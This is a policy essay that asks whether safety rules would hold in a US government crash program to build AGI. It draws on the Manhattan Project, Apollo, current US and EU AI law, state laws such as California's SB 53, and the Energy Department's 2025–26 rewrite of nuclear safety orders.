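# Would safety rules still bind a government-run crash program to build advanced AI?

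## What a crash program is, and what it means for a rule to bind one

A crash program is a government effort that puts speed above cost and normal procedure because its leaders think they must beat a rival or meet a deadline. The best-known American examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the Apollo program, which put people on the moon in 1969. Since 2024, officials and writers in the United States have been proposing a crash program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Such a program would start with safety rules, some inherited from weapons and research programs and others written for AI. Sooner or later, one of these rules would slow the program down, for example by requiring a six-week test that the schedule has no room for, and the rule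 binds if the program follows it anyway.

Budget is a poor guide to how a crash program will treat its rules. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, put the Manhattan Project and Apollo at about the same size, roughly 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product a year, or $100 billion today. But the military ran the Manhattan Project in secret, with a single weapon as its goal, while civilians ran Apollo in public. Chessen and Martell prefer Apollo as a model for AGI mainly because they think secrecy would destroy public trust. Secrecy also matters for rules, since outsiders are much more likely to notice a breach in an open program.

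Pressure on procedure also appeared in exercises that the research organization RAND ran on how the US government might respond to AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would reward whoever achieved it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's traditional processes. The belief that being first matters is enough to create this pressure, even if nobody is reckless.

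### Three forms of state-led project

A government could run an AGI project itself, run it through contractors, or direct the work inside private companies.

In the agency-run form, the government employs the researchers and owns the computers and the models. Since the researchers and most of the hardware are now in private hands, it would probably have to take over existing companies. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, makes a left-wing case for doing so, arguing that AI is a dangerous enterprise that is already becoming embedded in the security state. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues the opposite and says that big new technologies usually prompt such demands.

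The contractor-run form is closer to how the Manhattan Project worked. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and the University of California managed Los Alamos, though people remember the project as an Army operation. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the Army's role as creating and securing the space in which the scientists could work. In an AGI version, the government would pay AI companies to build to its specification, perhaps on secure sites.

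In the loosest form, direction, the companies keep their owners and staff, and the government decides what they work on first, who gets the chips, or who may train the largest models at all. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a government project that monopolized the necessary computing power could in effect ban frontier training everywhere else without nationalizing any company. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the president require companies to fill defense orders first. In 2026, during a contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the act.

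Moving the work into government could reduce some risks and increase others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes security as an advantage of a national project, because a state can impose strict standards on staff, buildings and networks. It also warns that such a project would face pressure to develop and deploy quickly for national advantage, and that it could concentrate power. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US national project with today's lightly regulated private race. They rate the risk of misuse by outsiders as high in the private race and low in the national project, and the risk of war as medium in the private race and high in the national project. They rate the risk of loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop, as high in both.

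These ratings are the judgment of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt, so they are not neutral. Oddly, Barnett and Scher list a centralized ability to put safeguards in place as one of the main advantages of a national project, yet they don't rate the risk those safeguards should reduce as any lower under such a project. The ability to impose safeguards only helps if someone uses it even when doing so hurts the project.

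### How near such a project is

The most official proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and to have the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top grade in the defense priority system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Neither is a safety condition. The report defines AGI more strictly than most, and not quite consistently, as systems that are "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

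Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a newsletter critique, observes that the proposal comes close to command-and-control power over any resource the race might need, and that the commission offered almost no explanation for it. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to consist of contracts with AI companies, as he said the Manhattan Project and Apollo had, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked about humans losing control of AGI, he replied that there were risks along the way and that "we're gonna have to confront those issues". So the commission had taken a position on purchasing priority but not yet on what the program must do before it switches on a system.

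The best-known forecast came a few months earlier. In *The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagined something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture of cloud companies, AI labs and government, rather than literal nationalization. He expected the labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure location.

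Aschenbrenner also describes a situation that would strain a safety rule. Measurements of a model's safety look ambiguous, and delaying the next training run by three months could give a clearer answer. Then intelligence arrives that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He thinks ordinary regulation cannot handle such choices, which will be more like wartime decisions made by a serious chain of command, but he is not confident that a government project would decide well.

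*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a check of his predictions, found that by May 21, 2026, most of the technical ones had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones had not. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. His dates run to 2028, so these results are provisional.

Washington's actions so far look more like coordination. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2," a comparison cited in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), which criticizes such analogies. In November 2025, President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department and described in a quotation published by TRT World as a "dedicated, coordinated national effort." It joins government supercomputers, scientific datasets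 and AI models in one research platform. The program is for using AI in science, and building AGI is not its stated purpose. The White House's June 2, 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has a section on secure deployment of frontier models that gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency joint work to finish within 60 days. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) summarizes the approach as coordinating with private industry.

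Then, on October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which is a task force rather than a program to build AI. It will coordinate the federal effort and report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, noted that its members include the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries, and that its first report, on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's responsibility, is due within 120 days, which would be about February 1, 2027. The day after the announcement, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) observed that Trump had not said what powers the group would have. A week earlier, the heads of the AI companies had visited the White House and signed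 a voluntary accord under which, in the AP's description, the industry would effectively police itself.

As of early December 2026, no US government AGI project exists in any of the three forms. Some think none is coming. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, an opinion piece, calls a second Manhattan Project infeasible given how the administration sees the government's role in the economy, and proposes a partnership like the one that sped up Covid vaccines. That may be right about the government's intentions, but Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that a unified national project could have reached by the end of 2027 a scale of training run (about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> arithmetic operations) that its earlier work had considered for the end of the decade. The yearly cost would have been a smaller share of the economy than Apollo's. The 2027 date assumed a project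 that nobody has started, but Epoch also found that simply putting the existing computers under one organization would bring progress forward by about a year. This gives some idea of the pressure against a safety rule, since the three-month delay in Aschenbrenner's example would use up a quarter of that year.

### The ladder of rules

Whether a rule can survive such a trade depends partly on who has the power to change it. American rules form a hierarchy, and a lower rule has to give way to a higher one when the two conflict.

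| Rule | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Congress and the states | Normally two-thirds of both houses propose an amendment and three-quarters of the states ratify it |
| Statute (a law passed by the legislature) | Congress, normally with the president | Both houses pass a new law and the president signs it, or two-thirds of each house override a veto |
| Regulation (a rule an agency issues under a statute) | The agency | Normally public notice, a period for comments, then a final rule with reasons |
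| Internal order (a directive an agency gives itself or its contractors) | The agency head, or the president | A signature, with no public notice |
| Contract | The government and the company | An amendment both sides agree to; many federal contracts also let the government order certain changes alone |

Executive orders belong on the fourth rung because a president can revoke one quickly, even one that the same president signed. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which proposed the AGI program, recognized the weakness of executive orders elsewhere in the same list of recommendations. It urged Congress to turn an executive order on technology supply chains into a statute, so that legal challenges to its status would not hold back the agency enforcing it. The voluntary accord of autumn 2026 is not on the ladder.

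A rule's rank in the legal hierarchy protects it less than the table suggests. Congress can write a waiver power into a statute, which lets one official set aside in a day a requirement that would otherwise take a vote of both houses to change. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires notice and comment for regulations, exempts military and foreign affairs functions and matters relating to contracts, and it lets an agency skip the procedure for "good cause". A Defense Department AGI project could plausibly claim more than one of these exceptions, which would make its regulations about as easy to rewrite as its internal orders. Government lawyers can also change a rule's effect without changing its text, by concluding that it does not cover the case at hand.

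A safety clause in a contract binds only the parties who signed it, and if both want to go faster, neither has a reason to enforce it.

### Held, changed openly, or bypassed

Suppose a rule forbids any training run above a certain size until the previous model has passed a test for dangerous capabilities. The test is running late, and the program's director wants to start the next run.

If the director waits, the rule has held. If Congress amends the law, or the agency publishes a new limit and defends it, they have changed the rule openly. The new limit may be foolish, but people outside the program can see it and argue about it. If the run simply starts while the rule stays on the books, the program has bypassed it. An official might sign a waiver, or the staff might relabel the run as an "experiment", a word the rule does not mention. Lawyers might conclude in a classified memo that the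 limit does not apply to military systems. Managers might also conceal the size of the run, or break the rule without giving an excuse.

Waivers belong on that list even when they are lawful and public, because the classification depends on conduct rather than legality. Someone writing a safety rule wants to know whether the dangerous activity will happen before the test, and a lawful waiver allows that just as surely as a secret memo does. Whether the waiver was legal and who knew about it should be recorded separately.

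We learn very little from compliance with a rule that nobody had a reason to break. A rule counts as having held only if following it set the program back, usually by delaying it, and the program followed it anyway.

Most bypasses eventually end, and the time to correction measures how long that takes. It runs from the start of a bypass until the practice ends or comes under law. Exposure alone does not count as correction. If a program begins skipping its tests in March 2028, a newspaper reveals it in 2030, and Congress passes a law governing the practice in March 2032, the time to correction is four years, even though the public knew after two. Legalization counts as correction here because it puts the practice back under an enforceable rule, though it does not necessarily make the practice safe.

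The significance of this figure depends on the length of the program. The full-scale American effort to build an atomic bomb began in December 1941 and tested one in July 1945, a little over three and a half years later, so a correction that took four years would have come after the weapon. Apollo took about eight years from President Kennedy's speech to Congress in May 1961 to the first landing, so a four-year correction would have come in time to matter. For AGI, Situational Awareness imagines a critical period of a single year in which the situation changes every week. If that is roughly right, most of the remedies lawyers ordinarily count on would arrive too late.

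### Law or politics

Scholars of the American presidency disagree about whether legal rules constrain presidents much in an emergency. The two books that set out the disagreement most clearly both look back on the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that law hardly constrains the executive in a crisis. Legislators and judges know less than the executive branch and move more slowly, so they delegate or defer to it. The statutes that Congress passed in the 1970s to confine presidents contain vague terms and exceptions that executive branch lawyers know how to use. In their view, the main constraint on presidents is political. Presidents need votes, public support and a reputation for good faith, so one whom the public distrusts will often accept limits voluntarily, for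 instance by appointing people from the other party or promising to follow an independent panel.

Jack Goldsmith disagrees in *Power and Constraint* (2012). He had headed the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose legal opinions the executive branch treats as binding, and had withdrawn opinions that supported harsh interrogation. After 2001, in his account, courts reviewed the detention of prisoners, inspectors general investigated their own agencies, military and intelligence lawyers objected to operations, and reporters published secrets that advocacy groups then used in lawsuits. Together they forced real changes in detention, interrogation and surveillance. Goldsmith thinks they also strengthened the policies that survived, because many of these had a firmer legal basis by the time Barack Obama took office, and Obama kept them.

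The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Neither claims that Congress and the courts hold a president back in the first months of an emergency. They disagree about what causes the later retreat. When a president obeys a court, Goldsmith sees a legal constraint, while Posner and Vermeule can answer that the president obeyed because defiance would have been unpopular. No historical case will settle that, since unpopularity and illegality usually come together. But we can compare programs that faced similar pressure and ask whether it mattered that one rule was a statute and the other an internal order, or that there was an inspector who did not answer to the people responsible for the schedule. If the form of the rule or oversight made no difference to what happened or to how long correction took, Posner and Vermeule have the stronger argument, and anyone writing an AGI safety rule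 should spend the effort on public opinion.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on Goldsmith being right. He would trust the government with superintelligence because its laws, courts and checks and balances have lasted for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". His argument also requires government institutions to work much faster than they did after 2001.

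Secrecy is a problem for both accounts. Voters cannot punish a bypass they have never heard of, and judges can review one only if somebody brings it to court. An inspector or lawyer inside the program may know about it, which is some reason to prefer Goldsmith's list for a classified project. But many of the corrections he describes began with a leak.

### What the evidence can bear

Most of the records researchers can read are American. They suit a question about a US project but leave open whether the same patterns would appear in China, where courts and the press are weaker, or in Britain, where a majority government can normally change a statute quickly.

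The cases are also few, and people chose them because something instructive happened. If ten of fifteen rules failed, that would not mean a new rule had a two-in-three chance of failing. The older programs' hazards also differ from AI's. Doctors can eventually count the harm from radiation and untested vaccines, and a reactor cannot copy itself to another site.

The historical record is also incomplete. A scandal produces hearings, lawsuits and an inspector's report, but when an engineer waits six weeks for a test result because a rule requires it, the only trace is a line in a logbook that nobody declassifies. The record therefore probably makes rules look weaker than they are. But bypasses that no one discovered leave no trace either, and most of those presumably happened in the most secret programs. Nobody knows whether unreported compliance or undiscovered bypasses are more common.

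## Find out which rules would apply on the first day

If the president ordered an AGI project tomorrow, the project's lawyers would find plenty of rules about AI but hardly any that required a test for dangerous capabilities before the project trained or used a model. Congress has not passed a general AI safety law. The rules that exist mostly cover weapons, computer security, civilian agencies and companies that sell to the public, and several of them exempt national security work outright. The lawyers would spend much of their time on definitions, to work out which rules cover the project at all.

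### Europe's AI Act and the budget office's guidance

The European Union's AI Act is probably the broadest AI law anywhere, but Article 2(3) exempts AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. An American project that kept its models in the United States would mostly fall outside the Act anyway, because the Act covers systems and models that reach the European market or whose output is used in the EU.

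The word "exclusively" still leaves some models covered by the Act. Suppose a company trains one large model, gives the Pentagon a version of it and sells another version to European businesses. The European sale brings in the Act's duties for general-purpose models. For the most capable models, these include evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. These duties are closer to an AGI safety rule than anything in American federal law. But the company could avoid them by keeping its strongest model out of Europe, and it might accept losing those sales if the US government were a large enough customer.

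In the United States, the nearest equivalent for government is M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it and keep people in charge of it. It doesn't cover the intelligence agencies or AI that is part of a national security system. A 2014 statute defines such systems to include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons, as well as any system that must be kept secret at all times in the interest of defense or foreign policy. Classifying the project could therefore be enough to exempt it. Even an unclassified project might not be covered at first, because AI counts as high-impact when agencies rely on its output for decisions that affect people's rights or safety, and it's hard to describe a training run that way.

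### The national security memoranda

For about nineteen months, national security agencies had their own AI rules. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. AGORA's database entry, *National Security Memorandum on AI*, classes it as applying mainly to government and not to private companies. An accompanying framework prohibited certain uses of AI, including removing a human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

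Neither the memorandum nor the 2024 list of limits on military AI is still in force. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance."

The new memorandum requires national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. These would be reasonable criteria for an AGI safety rule, but the memorandum sets no thresholds for them. It also requires testing to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, but a model could pass those tests and still be able to help someone design a pathogen.

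The memorandum left some of the detail for later. It gave agencies until September 3, 2026 to issue a policy for AI in national security systems, and until October 3 to send standardized testing methods to White House officials for review. It also called for a classified annex, so the project's lawyers would be reading at least one document that outsiders couldn't check.

The privacy group EPIC thinks Trump's memorandum pays lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties, as it argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, views it more favorably in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, describing it as an attempt to require both speed and safeguards. Nguyen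 also identifies the change that would matter most to an AGI project, which is who tests the models. Frontier models went for voluntary testing under Biden to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body. Trump's memorandum moves testing inside the national security agencies and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for the results. An agency that built an AGI system could therefore end up examining its own work. Nguyen wants Congress to put the memorandum's main elements into law.

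### The autonomous weapons directive

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is perhaps the best-known American rule on military AI, but it contains less than people often expect. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, and all autonomous weapons must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The 2023 version took effect that January and was the first major update since 2012. It created a working group to support the senior reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

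The directive doesn't ban any weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for it, said in a briefing that Breaking Defense reported. He added that it doesn't cover science and technology work, meaning laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments. The 2023 text doesn't contain the phrase "human in the loop", and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the earlier version didn't either. Both versions exempt cyber weapons.

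The directive would not cover an AGI model in training, both because the model is not a weapon and because training it is research. If the finished model wrote malware for Cyber Command, the cyber exemption would apply. The directive would apply only once someone connected the model to something like an armed drone.

Trump's memorandum ordered an update of the directive by September 3, 2026, and a yearly review after that. The 2023 text applies until a new version replaces it, so anyone planning to rely on the directive should confirm which version is current. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on the meaning of "autonomous weapons", a basic term in the directive.

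### The defense authorization acts

Congress passes a defense authorization act nearly every year, and the one for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025, has a group of AI sections. They are statutes, so the Pentagon can't rewrite them. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for military program managers by a Navy officer, goes through them:

- Section 1512 gives the department 180 days to write a policy on AI cybersecurity and governance, covering threats such as model tampering, jailbreaks and the extraction of a model by outsiders.
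- Section 1513 requires a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI, as an extension of the department's existing ones.
- Section 1533 sets up a team to assess AI models. It must develop performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles.
- Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee, whose work includes looking ahead to AGI.

Section 1533 looks like the most useful of these for an AGI project, but Congress told the department to write a testing procedure without specifying what a model must pass, so a weak procedure would satisfy the statute. The sections also apply only to the Defense Department, so they would not cover the project if it moved to the Energy Department. The department also needs staff to carry out the rules. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*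 that Congress's auditors found the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was pushing for wartime speed in its January 2026 AI strategy.

The draft act for fiscal 2027 is more demanding, at least in the Senate. The committee text, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would put the review process of Directive 3000.09 into statute. Operators would need a way to intervene in systems or shut them down, and the department would have to record failures and near misses. The text would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would still allow AI to help with nuclear targeting. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, though around the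 same time the administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

This was still only a bill in the autumn. The House had passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with a Senate text that had only got as far as the committee. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called for stronger protections from Congress. None of this applies until Congress passes a final text and the president signs it. Even if the committee's text passed unchanged, most of it would concern the use of force, and the operational testing would come after the model existed.

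### Why state law may stop at the laboratory gate

Two states have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature later amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws require large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

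California's legislators anticipated conflicts with the federal government and wrote exceptions into SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and companies may redact what they publish to protect national security. The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal agency and a developer, so a Pentagon contracting officer could try to avoid it by writing a conflicting term.

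The Constitution would protect the project even without these clauses. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* in 1819, the Supreme Court has held that states may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it, a doctrine called intergovernmental immunity. Two cases about nuclear workers show how far this protection extends to contractors.

In *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988), a mechanic had fallen from a scaffold at a uranium enrichment plant in Ohio that the federal government owned and Goodyear Atomic ran. Ohio gave injured workers extra compensation if their employer had broken a state safety rule. Goodyear Atomic argued that Ohio could not regulate a federal nuclear plant. The Supreme Court agreed that states cannot directly regulate a federally owned plant doing federal work, even one run by a contractor, unless Congress clearly consents. But it ruled for the mechanic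 because a 1936 statute let states apply their workers' compensation laws on federal property just as they did elsewhere.

In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Court applied the same statute but reached the opposite result. Washington State had made it easier for sick workers at Hanford, where DuPont once produced plutonium, to claim compensation by presuming that their work had caused certain illnesses. The law covered only workers on federal contracts. The Court unanimously struck it down because Congress had consented to ordinary compensation law on federal sites, but had not clearly consented to a law that put heavier costs on federal contractors than on other employers.

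So a state can't write an AI safety law specially for a federal project, because of the Washington decision. It can apply a general AI safety law to a federally owned laboratory only with clear consent from Congress. Congress has given that consent for workers' compensation and for hazardous waste at weapons plants, but not for AI safety.

A contractor training models in its own building is a harder case. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court let a state require liquor suppliers to report and label what they shipped to military bases, even though this made sales to the government more expensive. But in *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), a federal appeals court decided that California probably could not apply its ban on private detention centers to a company holding immigration detainees for the federal government, even on the company's own property, because the ban would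 override the government's choice of how to do its work. A duty to file incident reports resembles the liquor rules, so it has a fair chance of surviving. A ban on training until the model passes a test would do more to delay a dangerous training run, but it looks more like the detention ban and is less likely to apply to a contractor.

### The Genesis Mission order

The closest thing to an existing crash program is the Genesis Mission, which the White House established in *Executive Order 14363* (2025). The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." The Energy Department must build a platform with enough computing power to train large-scale models, and AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. It must also look into robotic laboratories where AI directs the experiments. Much of this equipment would also suit an AGI project.

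The order's security requirements are fairly detailed. Section 3(b) requires the energy secretary to run the platform in line with classification rules, supply chain security and federal cybersecurity standards. Section 5(c) adds "uniform and stringent" controls on data access for outside partners, compliance with privacy and export rules, and the highest standards of vetting for users. These requirements all protect the platform from people, and none deals with what a model on the platform might do. The order does not contain the word "safety".

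Section 6 requires an annual report, with the first one due by November 24, 2026. The secretary must describe:

- the platform's operational status and capabilities
- progress in connecting the national laboratories and other research partners
- who is using the platform, including student researchers, and any related training
- research results, such as measurable advances, publications and prototypes
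- partnerships with companies, and any commercial products that come from them
- any further legal authority or help from other agencies that the mission needs

The list doesn't include safety evaluations of the models or accounts of accidents. A secretary could choose to add them, perhaps under research results. The order requires the report to cover student participation, but it wouldn't require the report to mention a test showing that a model on the platform could design a dangerous virus. The report goes to the president through the president's science adviser and the director of OMB. The order doesn't require a copy for Congress or the public.

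Under section 7(c), the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party against the United States." Most executive orders include this clause, and so does Trump's June memorandum. If the secretary let unvetted users onto the platform, an outside researcher could not sue to enforce the order. The order leaves enforcement to the people who want the platform built, though the president could dismiss the secretary and a lawsuit might still be possible under some other law.

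As Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, an executive order also can't supply money or new legal powers. The mission's growth therefore depends on Congress, which could attach conditions. Congress had already provided $150 million for Energy Department work on AI models, some of which the law describes as "self-improving". Sokhansanj and Arnold also found a gap in the oversight of biology research. The administration had withdrawn the 2024 policy on research with dangerous pathogens and, as of December 2025, had not finished a replacement.

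### How the form of the project changes the answer

A government deciding whether to run the project itself, hire contractors or direct private companies would also be choosing which rules apply, even if no one realized it.

| Rule | Agency-run | Contractor-run | Directed private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, if the work is exclusively for national security | Only for models the company also sells in Europe | Yes, for models on the European market |
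| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Only outside national security systems | Same, for AI that the agency uses | No, except where a civilian agency uses the model |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Doubtful on a federal site; reporting duties may survive on a private one | Yes, unless federal law or a federal order displaces them |
| Trump's June 2026 memorandum | Yes, for national security agencies | Through contract terms | Only through government contracts |
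| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons for the military only | Weapons for the military only | Weapons for the military only |
| AI sections of the 2026 defense act | If the Defense Department runs it | If the Defense Department is the customer | Only through defense contracts |

More outside law would apply under the directed form than under the others, mainly because the companies still have customers. Under the contractor-run form, a contractor who found a deployed model behaving dangerously would need permission to shut it down, possibly from the same officials who were in a hurry to deploy it. This is because Trump's memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The military understandably doesn't want suppliers to be able to switch off its systems. The Council on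 Foreign Relations experts connect the requirement to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual limits on the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

In the directed form, the government's main tool would probably be the Defense Production Act. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so a lawyer would first check whether they are still in force. The president can use the act to put defense orders first and to allocate materials, services and facilities, which here would mean chips and data centers. The act governs supply and doesn't require safety tests of what the supplies are used to build.

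The act can also weaken other rules. Section 707 protects a company from damages and penalties for anything it does or fails to do as a result of complying with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If a federal order required a training run to start on Monday, but the company's published safety framework required another month of tests, the company would have a good defense against a California fine.

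It is less clear whether the government could use the act to make a company remove its own safeguards. Commerce Department regulations allow a supplier to reject a priority order when the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale or payment. An AI company could argue that its limits on use are terms of sale, and the government could reply that the phrase covers only ordinary commercial matters such as price and delivery. Both readings seem plausible, and a company that could face criminal penalties for willful refusal might not want to test them.

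The act has also served safety purposes. In a 2023 executive order, Biden used its information-gathering power to require companies to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

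## Choose the legal form of the safety requirement

A testing requirement for an AGI project could have the same wording in a statute, a regulation, an internal order or a contract, but people in a hurry could remove some of these much more easily than others. Some recent evidence of how much more easily comes from the Energy Department, which in 2025 and 2026 set out to loosen rules of two different legal ranks for the same program and deadline.

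### Three reactors by the Fourth of July

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14301, which directed the energy secretary to approve at least three experimental nuclear reactors. The goal was for each to reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by July 4, 2026, a little over 13 months later. Kathryn Huff, a former head of the Energy Department's nuclear energy office, said that research reactors usually take at least two years from the start of construction (quoted in Brumfiel, 2026, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*).

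The department's Reactor Pilot Program offered companies a different regulator rather than money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, normally licenses commercial reactors, and a 1974 statute extends its authority to reactors operated to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. The Energy Department regulates its own research reactors. By classing the companies' prototypes as test reactors, the department brought them under its own rules, including those outside its national laboratories. Edwin Lyman, a physicist who has long criticized the nuclear industry, called this framework "legally dubious" in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026). Without any amendment to the 1974 statute, officials put the reactors in a category they thought it didn't cover, much as an AGI project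 might call a training run an "experiment".

Some of the department's own rules are regulations, and others are internal orders. Over the fall and winter of 2025, the department rewrote more than a dozen of the orders without telling the public, but gave the new versions to the ten companies in the program. Brumfiel obtained copies and found that the department had cut more than 750 pages, leaving about a third of the original text.

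| Subject | Old orders | New orders |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Seven directives, more than 500 pages in all | One order of 23 pages |
| Radioactive waste | A 59-page manual | A 25-page order with some lines from the manual |
| Radioactive discharges into public sewers | Prohibited, with a few exceptions | "Should be avoided" |
| Radiation doses | As low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit | No such requirement |
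| Critical safety systems | A named engineer responsible for each | No such requirement |
| Discharges that could reach water supplies | Best available technology | No such requirement |

Page counts are a crude measure, because a short rule can be strict. The new wording on sewers is better evidence, because an inspector can act against a company that does something the rules prohibit, but has a much weaker case if the rules only say the company should avoid it.

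The department could not treat its worker safety rules this way because they are in the Code of Federal Regulations. It had to publish its proposed changes and take comments, which it did from January 21 to February 20, 2026 (Nuclear News, *DOE looks to streamline worker safety and health regs*, 2026). The proposal would drop some approvals and some industry standards that the department considers too conservative. According to Brumfiel, these include standards for respiratory protection and welding. The proposal would strengthen the rules in one respect, by making clear that they also cover sites the department doesn't own. The department said workers would lose no protection, according to a notice from the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), a federal office that represents small businesses.

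So a welder could read the proposed change and object to it before it took effect, while someone living near a reactor had no way to learn that the sewer rule had changed. Staff had also started deleting the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle from the orders by August 2025, about five months before the department proposed the worker safety changes. Energy Secretary Chris Wright did not approve dropping the principle until January 2026, in a memo. A separate regulation on workers' radiation exposure contained the same principle, which neither a memo nor a new order could repeal.

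The worker safety regulation still might not hold, because the department could read every comment and adopt the change anyway. But changing a regulation required notice and some delay, while the orders could be changed without either.

### From disclosure to the deadline

Brumfiel's story appeared on January 28, 2026. In February, the department told NPR in a letter answering a Freedom of Information Act request that the orders were now on a public website. The department described the copies it had given to companies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while keeping safety and security standards. But the copies NPR had seen were marked "Approved" on their covers and were not marked as drafts, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

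Publishing the secret rewrite did not restore any of the old requirements. By the time it was published, about six months had passed since the first known deletions, and two companies had announced that they had completed their preliminary safety analyses with the department.

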